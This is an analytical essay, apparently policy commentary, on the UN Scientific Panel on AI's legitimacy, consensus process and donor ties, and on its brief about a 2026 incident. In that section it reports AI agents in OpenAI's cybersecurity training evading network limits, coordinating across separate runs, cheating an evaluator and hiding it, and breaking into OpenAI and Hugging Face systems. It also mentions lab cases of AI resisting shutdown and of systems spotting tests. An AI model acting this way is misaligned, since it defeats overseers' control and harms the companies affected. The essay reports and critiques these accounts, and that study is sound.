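The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Choosing the 40 members was more contentious, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Secretary-General António Guterres hoped the panel would let countries take part "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

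More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to its FAQ page, and no country could have more than two members. This breadth gives the panel a better claim to legitimacy than the Safety Report has, especially in developing countries.

The members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Their Preliminary Report came out on 1 July, just before an intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva. They had less than four months to cover the opportunities and risks of every non-military use of AI.

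In its disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous.

This disclaimer could cover very different situations. Suppose the report had 50 findings and the 40 members rejected an average of 5% of them, making 100 objections in all. If the objections were spread evenly, two members would reject each finding, and "broad consensus" would be a fair description. But if all 100 fell on five findings, half the panel would reject each of those five. The panel is most likely to split this way on findings about catastrophic risk, where officials most need to know whether the members agree.

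A week after the report's publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They found no account of how members settle the text when they disagree, what counts as consensus, or what happens to minority views. Part of the problem may go back to the resolution that founded the panel. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, notes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this resolution did not specify how the panel's rules of procedure would be set, unlike the founding resolutions for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels.

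Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel relies heavily on developers' test scores and on forecasts from groups close to them, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* (2026), a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, similarly complains that the panel's claims about Anthropic's Mythos model rest on pages by Anthropic and its partners. The panel could hardly have avoided such sources, because companies hold most of the evidence, but it could have marked which findings depended on them.

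The UN's publicity made this weakness worse. In a UN press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, said the inequalities described in the report were now "independently verified". But the panel's job is to analyse existing research, so it had verified very little itself.

Even the panel's definition of AI systems, as machines that "perceive, learn and act", caused an argument. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares it with earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition included "human-defined objectives" and systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, the EU restored the word "designed" in 2024, and the UN panel left out both designers and objectives. Salvaggio thinks this steers readers away from asking who is responsible. He acknowledges that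 the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment, so the definition alone is weak evidence of what its members believe. But it shows that 40 people can agree on wording that some readers find partisan.

### Donors and interests

The panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel doesn't say how much each gave, whether the support was in money or in kind, or what conditions came with it. They also found no published declarations of members' interests. They added that these gaps were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

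They disclosed their own interests more fully. Dignum had belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published their article had received money from the Omidyar Network.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in Byline Times on 25 September, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after the newspaper's investigation. How much this matters depends on the kind of tie. A member who currently advises an investor with shares in Anthropic might gain a good deal from a favourable report, while one who received an unrestricted grant years ago from a foundation that once gave money to OpenAI has little to gain. Published declarations would let readers see which kind of tie a member has.

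The UN's published rules address some of the criticism. According to its FAQ page, members must disclose any potential conflicts of interest, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and the UN doesn't review or approve the findings. The last point partly addresses Tucker and colleagues' worry that governments might filter the text as they do at the IPCC. But readers may not see the interests that members disclose to the UN.

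*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a stricter design before the panel existed. It would have barred people with direct ties to industry or governments from the core committee and let companies contribute through a separate council. The UN instead chose some members with backgrounds in the private sector or government. This gave the panel practical knowledge that a purely academic one might lack, but it also made public declarations of interests more important.

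Tucker and colleagues proposed five reforms:

- a published method for assessing evidence and settling disagreements
- public summaries of meetings, evidence and replies to reviewers
- rival views set out side by side, in calibrated language
- members' declarations, with a permanent committee to enforce rules on conflicts
- pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat

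The UN panel could adopt much of the second reform by publishing summaries of its closed meetings and keeping public access files, as the National Academies do. The fifth would be harder because it depends on governments, which may want public credit for the money they give.

### What the break-in added to the evidence

In July the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems were lacking. It also found that methods of testing AI were underdeveloped, that institutions able to assess AI independently were "embryonic", and that few governance measures had been shown to work in practice. Some of its most worrying evidence came from laboratories, where AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

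Its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, dealt with an incident outside the laboratory in which no person directed the AI agents' individual steps. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access. They communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

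The panel published the brief on 21 September, about two months after the last of these events, which was very fast for a body of 40 people. It labelled the brief an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates and keep earlier versions available. This was a good way to handle evidence that was still coming in, since readers can see what the panel changed.

In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio summarizes the argument. Researchers had warned that loss of control could occur when an AI system has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said all three conditions came together in the summer of 2026 "in a real system, not a laboratory".

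The incident fills only part of the gap that the panel described in July. The agents damaged real companies, which no laboratory test could show. But they were in training and tests meant to exercise their hacking skills, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what agents do in ordinary office work. A single incident also can't show how often such damage occurs.

The panel was still short of independent evidence. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The terms of METR's investigation had excluded OpenAI's safeguards and any broader pattern of incidents. Yet the panel's "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and it called the misaligned goals "not an isolated observation". Both claims may well be true, but the panel must have based them on the companies' accounts and other research, because METR's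 investigation wasn't designed to establish either.

The UN panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It wrote that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others think such outcomes highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring. The 1985 committee on nuclear winter had also worried that readers would mistake uncertainty for reassurance, so it gave a worked scenario and a range of temperatures. The UN panel could have done something similar, for example by working out what would have happened if the agents had been able to copy themselves to outside computers.

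The press release was less cautious. It didn't mention that experts were split, and it said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and that current training can lead agents to "knowingly violate safety instructions". The word "knowingly" assumes that agents understand the rules they break, which is disputed. Many people will read only the release, just as many readers of the IPCC's sea-level table never saw the warning in the text. The panel should have mentioned the split in the first few paragraphs of the release.

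### Misalignment or corporate misbehaviour?

The sharpest criticism of the brief came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They questioned why the panel had chosen this incident first and treated it as a problem peculiar to AI agents. They argued that the technology had worked as built, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving the agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few rules. In their view, the panel had presented a management failure as a technical mystery. They also objected that the panel itself was opaque.

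They have a good case about the panel's language. The panel explains in a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind. But elsewhere it compares the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology, and writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward to benefit the group. Readers could easily forget the disclaimer by then.

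However, Tucker and colleagues are just as certain of the opposite, treating it as well known that the agents' notes are only plausible text and reveal no intentions. Researchers can test whether such notes reflect what causes an agent's behaviour, for instance by changing the notes and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Until the results are clear, a panel would do better to print both readings and explain what evidence would favour each.

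The two sides also disagree less than the headlines suggest. If a company rewards its agents for finishing tasks and the agents learn to break into other companies' systems, then both the company has made a bad decision and the agents are misaligned. The panel's disclaimer attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The critics mainly dispute how to describe the first of Bengio's three conditions, the misaligned goal. They would presumably accept the other two, that the agents were capable enough and that OpenAI's precautions were poor.

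Different descriptions suggest different remedies. Tucker and colleagues want companies to be liable for the harm their systems do, which would not require anyone to accept a contested theory about catastrophe. The panel discussed liability but saw difficulties, including proving causation and handling losses too large for one firm to pay.

For a break-in like this one, the critics are largely right. The victim is known, the losses are limited and OpenAI can afford to pay. Liability works less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a risk that could cause $2 trillion of damage. Even under the strictest law, it can't pay more than it has, so it bears at most a quarter of the loss and has too little reason to be careful. After a catastrophe that killed most people, suing the company would be unrealistic. A government could therefore adopt the critics' remedy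 for ordinary incidents and still need technical safeguards for the rare disasters that experts disagree about.

### Agreeing on research instead of risk

The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July, avoids much of this argument by looking for agreement on what researchers should study. Its priorities include ways to monitor AI systems and intervene when they misbehave, ways to evaluate and control highly capable systems, and plans for responding to incidents. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including "least privilege", which means an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and "interruptibility", which means people can stop it.

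Experts can support such a list without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. A sceptic may want a reliable off switch because agents make expensive mistakes, while a worried researcher wants one because an agent might resist shutdown. Both would fund some of the same experiments. Several of the principles are also directly relevant to the OpenAI incident, in which agents exceeded their permitted access and cooperated in ways nobody intended. Basic precautions that almost everyone accepts might have prevented much of the damage.

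But experts agree more easily on research than on policy, and their agreement on research is weaker evidence. Researchers benefit when governments decide that a subject needs more research, and they lose nothing by recommending it. A list of research priorities also doesn't show how urgent the problem is. An official who has to decide whether a company may release a new agent next month needs to know what to do before the research is finished.

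### What each design gained and lost

| Publication | Who settled the text | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Chair and writers | A detailed review every year without line-by-line negotiation | No person or institution has to stand behind each finding |
| UN Preliminary Report | 40 members, by "broad consensus" | Experts from every region | Readers can't see which findings divided the members |
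| UN brief on the break-in | The same panel | A quick response to a real incident | Heavy reliance on evidence that OpenAI controlled |
| Singapore Consensus | Experts seeking shared research priorities | Support from people who disagree about the risk | Little help with decisions that can't wait |

All of these publications avoided the delays of a typical academy study, but at least one figure was soon out of date. In July the UN panel cited an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. By November METR's estimate was 3.6 months. The panel's promise to update its work during the year is therefore more valuable than another month of drafting.

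The UN panel and the Safety Report both warn that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them, and both describe the policymaker's problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be a mistake and waiting for proof may be too late. But Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, at least two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and both groups reviewed much the same research. Their agreement therefore gives governments weaker evidence about the size of the risk than it would if different people had reached it from different sources. An academy that wants to add to that evidence should choose a chair and most of its members from outside both groups.
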